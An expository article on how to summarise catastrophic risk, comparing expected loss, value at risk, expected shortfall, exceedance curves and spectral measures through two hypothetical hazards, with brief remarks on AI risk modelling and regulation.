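# Summarising catastrophic risk: one number, or several quantiles and time horizons

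## Losses, probabilities and time horizons

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of a loss far outside ordinary experience, such as thousands of deaths when a dam fails, or a pandemic that begins with a laboratory accident. Such losses are rare, so the people managing these risks seldom have a long record of past cases and work with estimated probabilities instead. They have to report their findings to a board, a regulator or the public. The analysis may cover hundreds of scenarios, but the report often gives only a single figure, such as an average yearly loss or the probability of a disaster.

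Two hypothetical hazards show what a single figure leaves out. Each year, hazard A has a 2% chance of killing 100 people, and hazard B has a 0.02% chance of killing 10,000. Each strikes at most once a year, independently of what happened in other years. Both cause an average of 2 deaths a year, but an emergency planner would hardly treat them alike. Hazard A strikes about twice a century on average. A region facing hazard B has roughly an 82% chance of going a thousand years without an event, but any event that does occur kills 100 times as many people as one from hazard A.

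### From the loss distribution to a quantile

The loss distribution is the list of possible losses over a stated period, each with its probability. Over one year, the possible losses are no deaths (98%) or 100 deaths (2%) for Hazard A, and no deaths (99.98%) or 10,000 deaths (0.02%) for Hazard B. Real distributions have many more entries, and the largest and least likely losses form the tail.

An exceedance curve shows the same information in a graph. For each size of loss, it gives the probability of a larger one. Hazard A's curve is flat at 2% for every loss below 100 deaths and falls to zero there. Hazard B's curve stays at 0.02% up to 10,000 deaths. So Hazard A is more likely to kill at least 50 people, but only Hazard B can kill 500. Engineers call the version that counts fatalities an FN curve. *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook from the Dutch technical university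 TU Delft, traces it to the nuclear industry of the 1960s. Engineers usually draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes so that accidents with ten deaths and accidents with a hundred thousand fit legibly on one page.

We get a quantile by reading the curve in the other direction, from a probability to a loss. The 99% quantile of yearly deaths is the smallest number that a year's deaths have at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. For Hazard A it is 100, because only 98% of years have no deaths. For Hazard B it is zero. The 99.99% quantile is still 100 for Hazard A, but 10,000 for Hazard B. The probability used (here 99% or 99.99%) is called the confidence level. People in finance call the quantile value at risk (VaR) and often report it alongside expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the cases beyond the confidence level.

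Insurers tend to start with the probability of exceeding a loss. In Verisk's *Summary EP table*, a help page from a vendor of catastrophe models, the loss with a 5% annual exceedance probability is also the 95th percentile of the annual loss distribution and the loss with a "return period" of 20 years.

"Confidence level" is an unfortunate term, since it has nothing to do with how confident anyone is in the estimate. The United States Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains how hydrologists estimate the flood that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. That flood is the 99% quantile of the river's yearly peak. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the hydrologists are 90% sure that the water level in such a flood lies between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. The 99% describes how the river's peak varies from year to year, whereas the 90% describes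 how sure the hydrologists are of their estimate, which they make by fitting a statistical distribution to a limited record.

A probability also needs a time horizon, the period over which losses count. Lengthening it can turn a small probability into a large one. USGS calculates that a house on land with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. This is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or one minus the probability of 30 years in a row without a flood. By the same calculation, Hazard A has about a 45% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years, and Hazard B about 0.6%.

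A loss quantile is incomplete unless it specifies a time horizon as well as a confidence level. European Union insurance law specifies both. An insurer's required capital corresponds to the value at risk at a 99.5% confidence level over one year, according to the article reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA.

### Risk as a set of triplets

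People have long disagreed about which of these objects should be called "risk". TU Delft lists eleven formal definitions from the social sciences alone, including the probability of a bad outcome, the seriousness of the worst outcome, the expected loss and the variance. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to pick a definition and explain it.

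Later writers have kept coming back to the definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in the first issue of that society's journal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, begin with three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of them:

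R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

A single event can cause several kinds of damage. Kaplan gives the example of a fire or explosion that has a 0.01% likelihood and would cause $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. With two kinds of damage, the curve becomes a surface, which analysts can print as a table. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce one for a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, with the number of people along one side and the radiation dose along the other. The probability that at least one person receives at least the smallest listed dose is about 1 in 85,000. The probability that a thousand or more people each receive a dose a million times larger is about 4 in a billion.

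Without probabilities, a description of risk only identifies what they call a hazard, meaning a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to both a rowboat and a liner, but crossing it in the rowboat is far riskier. Much of the work on advanced AI has so far described hazards without estimating probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, reports that scenarios of AI catastrophe are increasingly sophisticated but that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to them. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of the tests developers use to measure what their models can do. They argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it measures neither harm nor likelihood.

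Turning a list of triplets into an exceedance curve takes only sorting and addition. If a region faces Hazard A and Hazard B, and the two never strike in the same year, we can list the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities from the bottom row.

| Scenario | Deaths | Probability in a year | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0 | 97.98% | 100% |
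| Hazard A | 100 | 2% | 2.02% |
| Hazard B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The last column forms a staircase when plotted against deaths. It gives the probability of at least a given number of deaths, while the exceedance curve gives the probability of more than that number, so the two differ only at the steps. The probability of more than zero deaths is 2.02%, of more than 100 is 0.02%, and of more than 10,000 is zero. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* points out in a similar example that the area under the staircase equals the expected loss. Here the area is 100 × 2.02% plus 9,900 × 0.02%, or 4 deaths a year, 2 from each hazard.

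With more scenarios the steps get smaller, and Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth curve through them. They justify this by saying that each "scenario" is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the addition would count some events twice.

The list also has to be complete, and this is the method's weakest point. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, who worries about the scenarios nobody has thought of. They respond by adding a row to the table, labelled "other", and giving it a probability like any other row. The evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has occurred so far, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much this should affect the estimate.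 For catastrophes, the effect may be small. Fifty years without an event are 99% likely under Hazard B and only slightly more likely under a hazard ten times rarer, so observing them does little to show which hazard we face. Still, the extra row makes the analyst estimate a probability that would otherwise be zero by default.

### Why not multiply?

Many engineers learn that risk is probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick call this misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". Their first reason concerns a single scenario: multiplication puts a likely small accident on a par with an unlikely enormous one, as it does with Hazards A and B. Where there are many scenarios, multiplying and adding gives the mean of the curve, and they hold that the risk is the curve itself. A single number, they write, is "not a big enough concept" to communicate the idea of risk. (They go on to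 say that one curve is not enough either, since there is doubt about the curve, and that it takes a family of them.)

Kaplan and Garrick do not deny that an analyst can calculate a single number. One way is to rate how bad each loss is on a scale U(x) and take the probability-weighted average, Σ pᵢU(xᵢ). If 10,000 deaths count as more than a hundred times as bad as 100 deaths, Hazard B scores worse than Hazard A. This ranking can be used to make a decision, but a reader who receives only the score cannot work back to the probabilities or tell how much of the difference came from the analyst's scale. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to compare the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra price.

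Not everyone thinks the average is such a poor summary. TU Delft uses expected loss as its primary definition and supplements it with the curve, because the average alone cannot distinguish many small accidents from a few huge ones. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the expected value may be enough for someone who cares about average losses, but not for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives the extremes more weight.

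Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) went further towards using the average in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of major chemical sites that it has since withdrawn. HSE's software calculated both an expected number of deaths and an index of societal risk. After research questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight, HSE told inspectors to rely on the expected number. To set a limit, HSE staff took one published point on an FN curve and assumed a line through it with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Hazards A and B lie exactly on a line with this slope, so a regulator who sets the limit this way treats them as equally tolerable, knowingly or not.

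The dispute is therefore partly about values. The curve cannot settle it, but it leaves readers free to weigh the two hazards for themselves.

### Estimate, criterion, public message

People use risk figures as estimates of what may happen, as criteria (limits that reported figures must meet), and as messages to the public. The "100-year flood" has served all three purposes.

The 1% flood is an estimate that hydrologists calculate from the yearly peaks at a river gauge. It can be wrong, it improves with a longer record, and it shifts when people pave over land upstream or the climate changes. It also became a criterion in the 1960s, when the United States government chose it as the basis for the National Flood Insurance Program. According to USGS, officials thought it was a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. Choosing 1% was a decision about how much risk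 to tolerate, so river data could not prove it right.

The figure has worked poorly as a public message because "100-year flood" sounds as if each flood will be followed by a century without another. A thousand years of records would contain about ten such floods at irregular intervals, some of 15 years or less and others of 150 years or more. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" have ranged from 4 to 28 years. USGS now encourages people to express the same estimate as an annual exceedance probability.

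Paté-Cornell insists on keeping estimates free of the decision maker's preferences, which belong to the later step of deciding what to do. Verbal labels make this hard because they combine an estimate with a judgement. When an official calls a risk "low", a reader who disagrees cannot tell whether they dispute the estimate or the view that a risk of that size is acceptable.

For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds fixed beforehand. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, first estimate the probability and severity of harm, then apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin. They publish summaries where necessary. The estimate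 may be a full probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical".

Losing detail can matter for one use and not for another. A homeowner deciding whether to buy flood insurance may need only the 26%, while an engineer designing a levee also needs the levels of rarer floods and some idea of how uncertain they are. Whether to report more than one number therefore depends on what the single number leaves out and on the extra work involved. Each additional quantile or horizon needs its own evidence, often from further into the tail, where evidence is scarcest, and somebody has to read the result and act on it.

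## What expected loss, quantiles and tail averages leave out

A risk measure turns a loss distribution into one number. The best known are expected loss, value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). Each summarises the distribution differently, and VaR and ES can rank the same two hazards in opposite orders.

### Definitions

Let L be the loss over the stated period. If the possible losses are x₁, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected loss is their probability-weighted average:

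E[L] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

VaR at confidence level α is the α-quantile of L:

VaR(α) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α.

ES at the same level is the average of all the quantiles from α upwards:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) points out that value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss in the worst cases, whereas expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in those cases. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) defines both measures the same way.

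Suppose an analyst simulates 10,000 years of each hazard and sorts them from worst to best. About 200 of Hazard A's years have 100 deaths each, so the worst 500 years (the worst 5%) contain 20,000 deaths, an average of 40 a year. Hazard B has about two years with 10,000 deaths each, so its worst 500 years also average 40. For both hazards, the mildest of the 500 years has no deaths, so the 95% VaR is zero.

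The two hazards have different VaR and ES when the analyst looks only at the worst 100 years. Under Hazard A, each of those years has 100 deaths, so VaR and ES are both 100. Under Hazard B, the deaths from the same two disasters are averaged over 100 years instead of 500, so ES rises to 200 while VaR stays at zero.

| Deaths in a year | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 | 2 |
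| 95% VaR | 0 | 0 |
| 95% ES | 40 | 40 |
| 99% VaR | 100 | 0 |
| 99% ES | 100 | 200 |

A planner using the 99% VaR will worry about Hazard A and ignore Hazard B, while one using the 99% ES will consider Hazard B twice as bad as Hazard A. Above a confidence level of 99.98%, VaR is higher for Hazard B. ES is equal for the two hazards up to 98% and higher for Hazard B above that.

The 95% ES figures agree because the whole of each expected loss falls within the tail. This happens whenever the chance of any loss is smaller than 1 − α, and ES is then the expected loss divided by 1 − α, which here is 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40. So for a hazard with less than a 5% chance of striking in a year, the 95% ES adds no information beyond the expected loss.

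Reporting all three measures together can also fail to distinguish very different hazards. A 0.5% yearly chance of 400 deaths and a one-in-500,000 yearly chance of a million deaths both have the same values as Hazard B: an expected loss of 2, a 99% VaR of zero and a 99% ES of 200.

Some writers define ES more simply, as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This gives the same result when losses vary continuously, but it can be badly wrong for hazards like these. Hazard B's 99% VaR is zero, so the simpler definition averages over every year and gives 2 deaths. Hazard A still gets 100, which reverses the ranking. Acerbi and Tasche explain that losses at or above VaR can make up far more than the worst 1% of cases, as they do for Hazard B.

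### Inside the tail

VaR does not depend on how bad the losses beyond it are. Guégan and Tarrant (2018), in *On the Necessity of Five Risk Measures*, compare two assets that each earn $2 million with probability 95%. The first loses $1 million with the remaining 5% probability. The second loses $1 million with probability 1% and $1 billion with probability 4%. At a confidence level of 95.5%, both have a VaR of $1 million, but ES is $1 million for the first and about $889 million for the second. (Guégan and Tarrant set the level at exactly 95%, where the quantile jumps and its value depends on the convention used.) A higher confidence level would reveal the second asset's possible $1 billion loss, but they point out that the same example can be built for any level by making that loss rarer.

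ES includes the enormous loss, but only as part of an average. In a companion paper, *Viewing Risk Measures as Information*, Guégan and Tarrant (2018) draw three distributions that all have a 95% VaR of 0 and a 95% ES of 10. They differ only in the worst 5% of cases. In the first distribution, those losses are spread evenly between 0 and 20. In the second, they range from 0 to 15, and larger losses are steadily more likely. In the third, they range from 0 to 30, and larger losses are steadily less likely. A loss above 20 has a probability of about 0.6% in the third distribution and is impossible in the other two.

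The second shape looks odd because people usually expect larger losses to be rarer. Guégan and Tarrant argue that it could arise at a bank that lends in a single neighbourhood, where every foreclosure lowers the value of nearby houses and makes the next foreclosure more likely. Any disaster in which each loss makes further losses more likely could plausibly produce a similar tail.

### Adding risks together

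Banks use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold, but the VaRs of separate parts of a business may not indicate the risk of the whole. In an example from Guégan and Tarrant, a bank can make one loan of $2 million or two independent loans of $1 million. Each loan has a 4% chance of default, and a default loses the full amount. Each loan on its own has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of no loss is 96%. With two loans, the chance of no default is 0.96², or 92.16%, which is less than 95%. The chance of exactly one default is 7.68% and of two is 0.16%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is $1 million.

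The bank's VaR has gone up even though a total loss of $2 million is now 25 times less likely. Its 95% ES has fallen from $1.6 million to about $1.03 million, and its expected loss is still $80,000.

The same thing can happen with deaths. Suppose a country has three regions, each with its own independent Hazard A. Each region's 95% VaR is zero, so the regional figures add up to zero. But the country as a whole has a 5.9% chance of at least one event in a year, so its 95% VaR is 100 deaths.

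A measure is subadditive if the figure for a combined risk is never more than the sum of the figures for its parts. This is one of four properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed for any sensible risk measure. With losses as positive numbers and ρ as the measure, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if L₁ is never larger than L₂, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂).
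- Translation invariance: a certain extra loss of a raises the figure by a, so ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a.
- Homogeneity: multiplying every loss by h ≥ 0 multiplies the figure by h, so ρ(hL) = hρ(L).
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

Artzner and colleagues call a measure with all four properties coherent. The expected loss and ES are coherent. VaR has the first three properties but does not always have the fourth, subadditivity. It is subadditive in some special cases, including normally distributed losses at confidence levels above 50%, but catastrophe losses, which are usually zero and occasionally enormous, are far from normally distributed.

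Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that ES is subadditive. If we simulate many years of two risks together and pick out the worst 5% of years for the combined loss, the average combined loss in those years is the sum of the two risks' average losses. Those years may not be the worst for either risk alone, so neither average can be higher than that risk's own ES. The argument fails for the shortcut definition, which may average over a different number of years for each risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that ES can lose its coherence in this way when the loss distribution has jumps.

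Coherent measures also have an interpretation in terms of scenarios. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure amounts to choosing a set of alternative probability assignments, working out the expected loss under each, and reporting the highest. For the 99% ES, the set contains every assignment that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 100. Hazard B's 0.02% can then rise to 2%, which gives an expected loss of 200 deaths. Hazard A's 2% can rise all the way to certainty, which gives 100. So the 99% ES is an expected loss under deliberately pessimistic probabilities. (ES gives every quantile beyond the confidence level the same weight, while the wider family of spectral risk measures allows larger losses to count for more.)

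Researchers disagree about how much coherence should matter. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. Emmer and colleagues also favour ES, but acknowledge that it is harder to check against past losses.

Guégan and Tarrant are less sure that spreading risk is always good. They repeat a puzzle about a castaway on an island with three springs, some of which may contain poison. If each spring has an independent 10% chance of being deadly, drinking from one carries a 10% risk of death, and drinking from all three carries a 27% risk. Subadditivity still holds, because 27% is less than the 30% sum of the separate risks, but spreading has increased the danger. Drinking less from each spring may not help, since half a cup of poison may be as deadly as a full one, whereas a bank that halves a loan halves its possible loss.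 A country that moves its most dangerous virus research from one laboratory to three, each capable of starting a pandemic, may raise its risk in the same way as the castaway.

Homogeneity is also debatable when the losses are lives. A planner who counts 10,000 deaths as more than a hundred times as bad as 100 deaths deliberately rejects it. The coherence properties make most sense for the use Emmer and colleagues have in mind, where the figure is the capital held as a buffer against losses. Failing subadditivity is a serious defect in a figure that people intend to add up. Whether a coherent measure also ranks catastrophes properly depends on how much worse the planner thinks the larger ones are.

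### Tails without an average

For some loss distributions the expected loss and ES are infinite. The standard example is a Pareto tail, where the probability of exceeding a loss falls as a power of its size:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^β for every x above a minimum m.

The exponent β is called the tail index, and a smaller β means a heavier tail. The expected loss is the area under the exceedance curve, which here is m plus the integral of (m/x)^β from m to infinity. This equals βm/(β − 1) when β is greater than 1, and is infinite otherwise. VaR is m/(1 − α)^(1/β), which is finite for every β. ES is VaR times β/(β − 1) when β is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The multiplier grows quickly as β approaches 1, from 2 when β is 2 to 11 when β is 1.1.

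The expected loss is infinite for a hazard whose yearly probability of killing more than x people is 2/x for every x from 100 upwards, and which otherwise kills nobody. Plotted on logarithmic scales, these probabilities form the straight line through Hazards A and B, with the slope of −1 that HSE staff used for their limit on chemical sites. Events that kill between 100 and 1,000 people add about 4.6 deaths a year to the expected loss. Events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 add another 4.6, and so does every further tenfold step, without limit.

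A catastrophe can't kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite. But the calculated average depends heavily on where the analyst caps the tail. If we cap deaths at a million, the expected loss is about 20 a year and the 99% ES is about 1,900. If we cap them at 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the figures are about 38 and 3,700. The 99% VaR is 200 in both cases. Past losses are almost no use for choosing the cap. They don't clearly reveal the problem either, because the average of any finite record is finite, however heavy the tail it came from.

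This is the best argument for VaR in the far tail, although VaR can fail to be subadditive there. Emmer and colleagues cite a theorem that, for independent losses with the same Pareto-type tail of index β, VaR is subadditive at very high confidence levels only if β is at least 1. When β is ½, the VaR of two losses together approaches four times the VaR of one, whereas subadditivity allows at most twice.

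### Two distributions, one score

A short argument shows that no continuous formula would do better. A formula is continuous if the score changes very little when the probabilities change very little.

Suppose the only possible losses are 0, 100 and 10,000 deaths. A distribution then consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and we can plot it as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one of the losses is certain. Hazard A lies on the edge between 0 and 100, very near the corner for 0, and Hazard B lies on the edge between 0 and 10,000, even nearer that corner. A risk measure assigns a score to every point in the triangle.

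Suppose P and Q are opposite points on any circle inside the triangle, and D is the score at P minus the score at Q. Rotating the diameter by half a turn swaps P and Q, so the difference becomes −D. Because the difference changes continuously from D to −D, it must be zero at some angle along the way. At that angle, the two ends of the diameter are different distributions with the same score.

Two distributions can have the same expected loss but very different probabilities that nobody dies. For example, the probabilities of 0, 100 and 10,000 deaths could be about 53.1%, 13.3% and 33.5% under one distribution, and about 13.5%, 53.3% and 33.1% under another. Both have an expected loss of about 3,367 deaths.

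Reporting more scores does not remove the problem, though more possible losses are then needed to produce it. With four possible losses, the distributions fill a tetrahedron, which contains a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, for any two continuous scores, there is a pair of opposite points on the sphere between which neither score differs. (Similarly, some two opposite points on the Earth's surface always have the same temperature and the same air pressure, assuming that both vary continuously.) The theorem holds in every dimension, so the argument extends to any number of scores. With k + 2 possible losses, the distributions fill a (k + 1)-dimensional shape, which contains a k-dimensional sphere, and for any k continuous scores, there is a pair of opposite points on that sphere between which none of the scores differs.

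So no fixed number of continuous scores can identify every loss distribution. With n possible losses, it takes n − 1 numbers, and n − 1 of the probabilities are enough. But this does not prove that the two distributions with matching scores are both realistic, or that anyone would act differently on them. Guégan and Tarrant similarly concede that infinitely many distributions could share all five measures they want banks to report, but most of those distributions would be very strange. The case against a particular summary therefore has to rest on examples like Hazards A and B, where the difference would matter to a planner.

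A computer can store an entire exceedance curve as one very long number, so one number can be enough. Suppose a region faces both hazards, with probability 0.0200 for 100 deaths and 0.0002 for 10,000. Alternating the digits of the two probabilities gives 0.00200002, from which anyone who knows the code can recover both. Georg Cantor used this kind of trick in the 1870s to show that a line has as many points as a square. The method also works for a whole curve, because the curve's heights at all rational values determine the rest, and the digits of those heights can be interleaved into a single endless decimal.

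The code escapes the argument because it is not continuous. If the probability of 100 deaths falls slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0199, the code drops from 0.00200002 to 0.00109092. If the probability of 10,000 deaths rises by half, from 0.0002 to 0.0003, the code changes only in its eighth decimal place. Rounding the code to five decimal places erases Hazard B. The code stores the distribution, but its size means very little until somebody decodes it. A usable score also has to tolerate errors in the probabilities, which for catastrophes are rough estimates. Emmer and colleagues require this of risk measures too, because otherwise a small error in the loss distribution could have a huge effect on the result.

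Quantiles are not continuous either, so the circle argument does not cover them. If the probability of an event that kills 10,000 people rises from 0.99% to 1.01%, the 99% VaR jumps from zero to 10,000. (Emmer and colleagues list VaR as continuous, but this holds only where the quantile does not jump.)

Quantiles fail for a simpler reason. With three possible losses, VaR can take only three values, but there are infinitely many distributions. The 99% VaR, for example, is zero whenever the chance of no deaths is at least 99%, whatever the other two probabilities are. Adding quantiles doesn't solve this, because even ten quantiles can take only 66 different sets of values. Where losses vary continuously, quantiles can take any value, but two distributions with the same reported quantiles can still spread probability differently between them, or have very different worst losses beyond the last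 one.

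## When one number is enough

A single risk figure can be enough for a decision even if it doesn't identify the loss distribution. The case for using one starts from the choice the decision-maker faces: a regulator considering a chemical plant can approve it or refuse it, however many scenarios the analysts have examined.

### From a decision to a number

Deciding which plants to approve means sorting risks into acceptable and unacceptable. *Meyer Risk Measures* (Laudagé and Liebrich, 2025) describes how to do this in finance with one number, the smallest amount of extra capital that would make an investment acceptable. An investment passes if it needs no extra capital. If it fails, the number is the amount of capital it lacks.

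Sorting risks into two groups does not require a full ranking. A regulator could set one limit for the 99% VaR and another for the 99.9% VaR, and require a plant to meet both. But the regulator could apply the same rule with one number, by dividing each VaR by its limit and approving the plant if the larger ratio is at most 1. A ranking is needed when there is too little money to address every risk, for example when a government can afford to remove Hazard A or Hazard B but not both.

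The next premise is that a consistent ranking can always take the form of one number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem to this effect in the 1940s. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out its conditions, which for a planner comparing loss distributions P, Q and R are:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, the planner finds one worse or both equally bad.
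- Transitivity: if P is at least as bad as Q, and Q is at least as bad as R, then P is at least as bad as R.
- Continuity: if P is worse than Q and Q is worse than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as bad as Q.
- Independence: if P is at least as bad as Q, it remains so when the planner mixes both with the same third distribution in the same proportion.

A planner meets these conditions if and only if some scale of harm H exists such that the planner always ranks distributions by their expected harm:

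p₁H(x₁) + p₂H(x₂) + … + pₙH(xₙ).

Kaplan and Garrick thought an analyst could calculate this kind of score but should not mistake it for the risk. To set the scale, we count no deaths as 0 and 100 deaths as 1, then ask the planner what probability of 10,000 deaths, with no deaths otherwise, would be exactly as bad as 100 deaths for certain. If the answer is 0.5%, then 0.005 × H(10,000) = 1, so 10,000 deaths count as 200. Hazard A then scores 0.02 and Hazard B scores 0.04.

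Any continuous score gives some pairs of different distributions the same value. This does not matter to a planner who judges distributions only by their expected harm and uses that as the score. The planner considers two distributions with the same expected harm equally bad, so knowing how they differ would not change the decision.

The argument depends on its conditions, and critics have disputed several. Defenders of completeness point out that people have to choose anyway. The economist Robert Aumann replied in 1962 that rationality does not require definite preferences between hypothetical gambles people will never face. Suppose a planner can say only that 10,000 deaths are between 100 and 300 times as bad as 100 deaths. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, represent preferences like these with a set of scales instead of one. Hazard B is at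 least as bad as Hazard A on every scale in this planner's range. If Hazard B were half as likely, it would score between 0.01 and 0.03, against 0.02 for Hazard A, and the planner could not rank the two.

Continuity is hard to accept for the very worst outcomes. Some people would refuse any increase in the probability of human extinction in return for fewer ordinary deaths. If they rank risks first by the probability of extinction and then by expected deaths, no single number can reproduce their ranking. Each probability of extinction would need its own interval of scores, and there are more possible probabilities than separate intervals on the number line. Many people hold a milder version of this view, that no chance of losing their life is worth £10. Stefánsson has a good reply, which is that they would presumably cross a road to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small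 risk of death.

Many people violate independence in an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. In Stefánsson's version, they prefer £2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. The second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first and a 66% chance of getting nothing, so these preferences violate independence. People who hold them may still be able to rank every risk by one number, but that number cannot be an expected harm.

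The last premise is that a single number is practical to use. MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, surveys ways to reduce a loss distribution to a few numbers or a category, and recommends a numerical index for comparing risks, finding the most serious one and tracking changes over time. The drop in the index after a safety improvement also measures the benefit. A single limit is also easier to enforce, because a company that exceeds it cannot point to another figure that looks better, though it may find ways to manipulate the figure being limited.

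### One exceedance curve below the other

Sometimes the choice of number hardly matters. Suppose a new warning system halves the probability of Hazard A. The exceedance curve for losses below 100 deaths drops from 2% to 1%, and it doesn't rise anywhere. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. According to *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023), it is equivalent to VaR being no higher at any confidence level. Everyone who prefers fewer deaths will prefer the region with the warning system, and no sensible risk measure will rank that region as more dangerous. The size of the improvement still depends on the measure. The expected loss halves, the 99% VaR falls from 100 to zero, and the 95% VaR stays at zero.

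The curves for Hazards A and B cross at 100 deaths, so neither dominates in this sense. A weaker relation, second-order stochastic dominance, requires only that ES be no higher at any confidence level. Hazard A meets this requirement, since its ES equals Hazard B's up to 98% and is lower above that. If we replace every event that kills 100 people with a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 99% chance of none, Hazard A turns into Hazard B. Any planner who thinks each further death is at least as bad as the one before will therefore find Hazard B at least as bad as Hazard A. Ranking the hazards by 99% VaR makes Hazard A worse, which is inconsistent with the judgement of every such planner.

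Agreement like this is rare. Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, calls stochastic dominance "very partial". Laudagé and Liebrich repeat an example in which stochastic dominance cannot rank a certain $1 against a 99% chance of $1,000,000, because somebody with an extreme aversion to risk would take the dollar. They rank more pairs by considering only people whose aversion to risk exceeds some threshold, but many pairs remain unranked. They count it as an advantage that a risk measure always produces a decision, but for the unranked pairs that decision depends on which measure the analyst picked.

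Hart describes two indices of riskiness that rank any two gambles without relying on any one person's attitude to risk. One, due to Aumann and Roberto Serrano, is the number R that solves E[exp(−g/R)] = 1, where g is the gain from the gamble. Both indices compare gambles by how widely risk-averse people reject them, and both require a positive expected gain. A pure hazard offers no gain, so everyone rejects it and the equation has no solution. The indices could apply to a plant whose profits outweigh its expected damage, but someone would first have to put deaths and money on the same scale.

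### Distributions of known shape

One number is also enough when the analyst knows the shape of the loss distribution and needs only its scale. The table shows three investments, each with a 99% VaR of $100 million.

| Shape of the distribution | 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR | 99.99% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | $100 million | $133 million | $160 million |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | $100 million | $316 million | $1 billion |
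| Pareto, tail index 1 | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The quantiles of a normal distribution centred on zero are fixed multiples of its standard deviation (2.33, 3.09 and 3.72 at the 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% levels), so the 99.9% quantile is always 1.33 times the 99% quantile. With a Pareto tail of index β, a loss that is ten times less likely to be exceeded is 10^(1/β) times as large, which is about 3.2 times when β is 2 and 10 times when β is 1. A reader who knows which distribution applies, including the value of β for a Pareto tail, can therefore work out the other quantiles from the 99% quantile.

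MacKenzie makes a similar point about the mean and standard deviation, which describe a distribution more fully the closer it is to normal. The gains and losses on many small, independent investments may be close to normal, but catastrophe losses are not. A reader can't tell which row applies from the $100 million figure alone, and needs either data on past losses or an understanding of how the losses arise. If the evidence is consistent with any tail index between 1 and 2, the 99.99% VaR could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion, even if the 99% VaR is exactly right.

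### Averaging all the quantiles

Instead of picking one quantile, an analyst can average all of them and give the worse ones more weight. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, calls the result a spectral risk measure:

M = ∫ φ(u) VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent exactly when its weights φ(u) are never negative, average 1, and never fall as the losses get worse. Equal weights, which give the expected loss, meet these conditions, and so do the weights for ES. VaR fails them because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

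Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, study weights that rise exponentially:

φ(u) = k e^(−k(1−u)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

A larger k means stronger aversion to risk. The worst 1% of years receive about 5% of the total weight when k is 5, and about 22% when k is 25. For a hazard that kills x people with probability q, the measure equals x(1 − e^(−kq))/(1 − e^(−k)).

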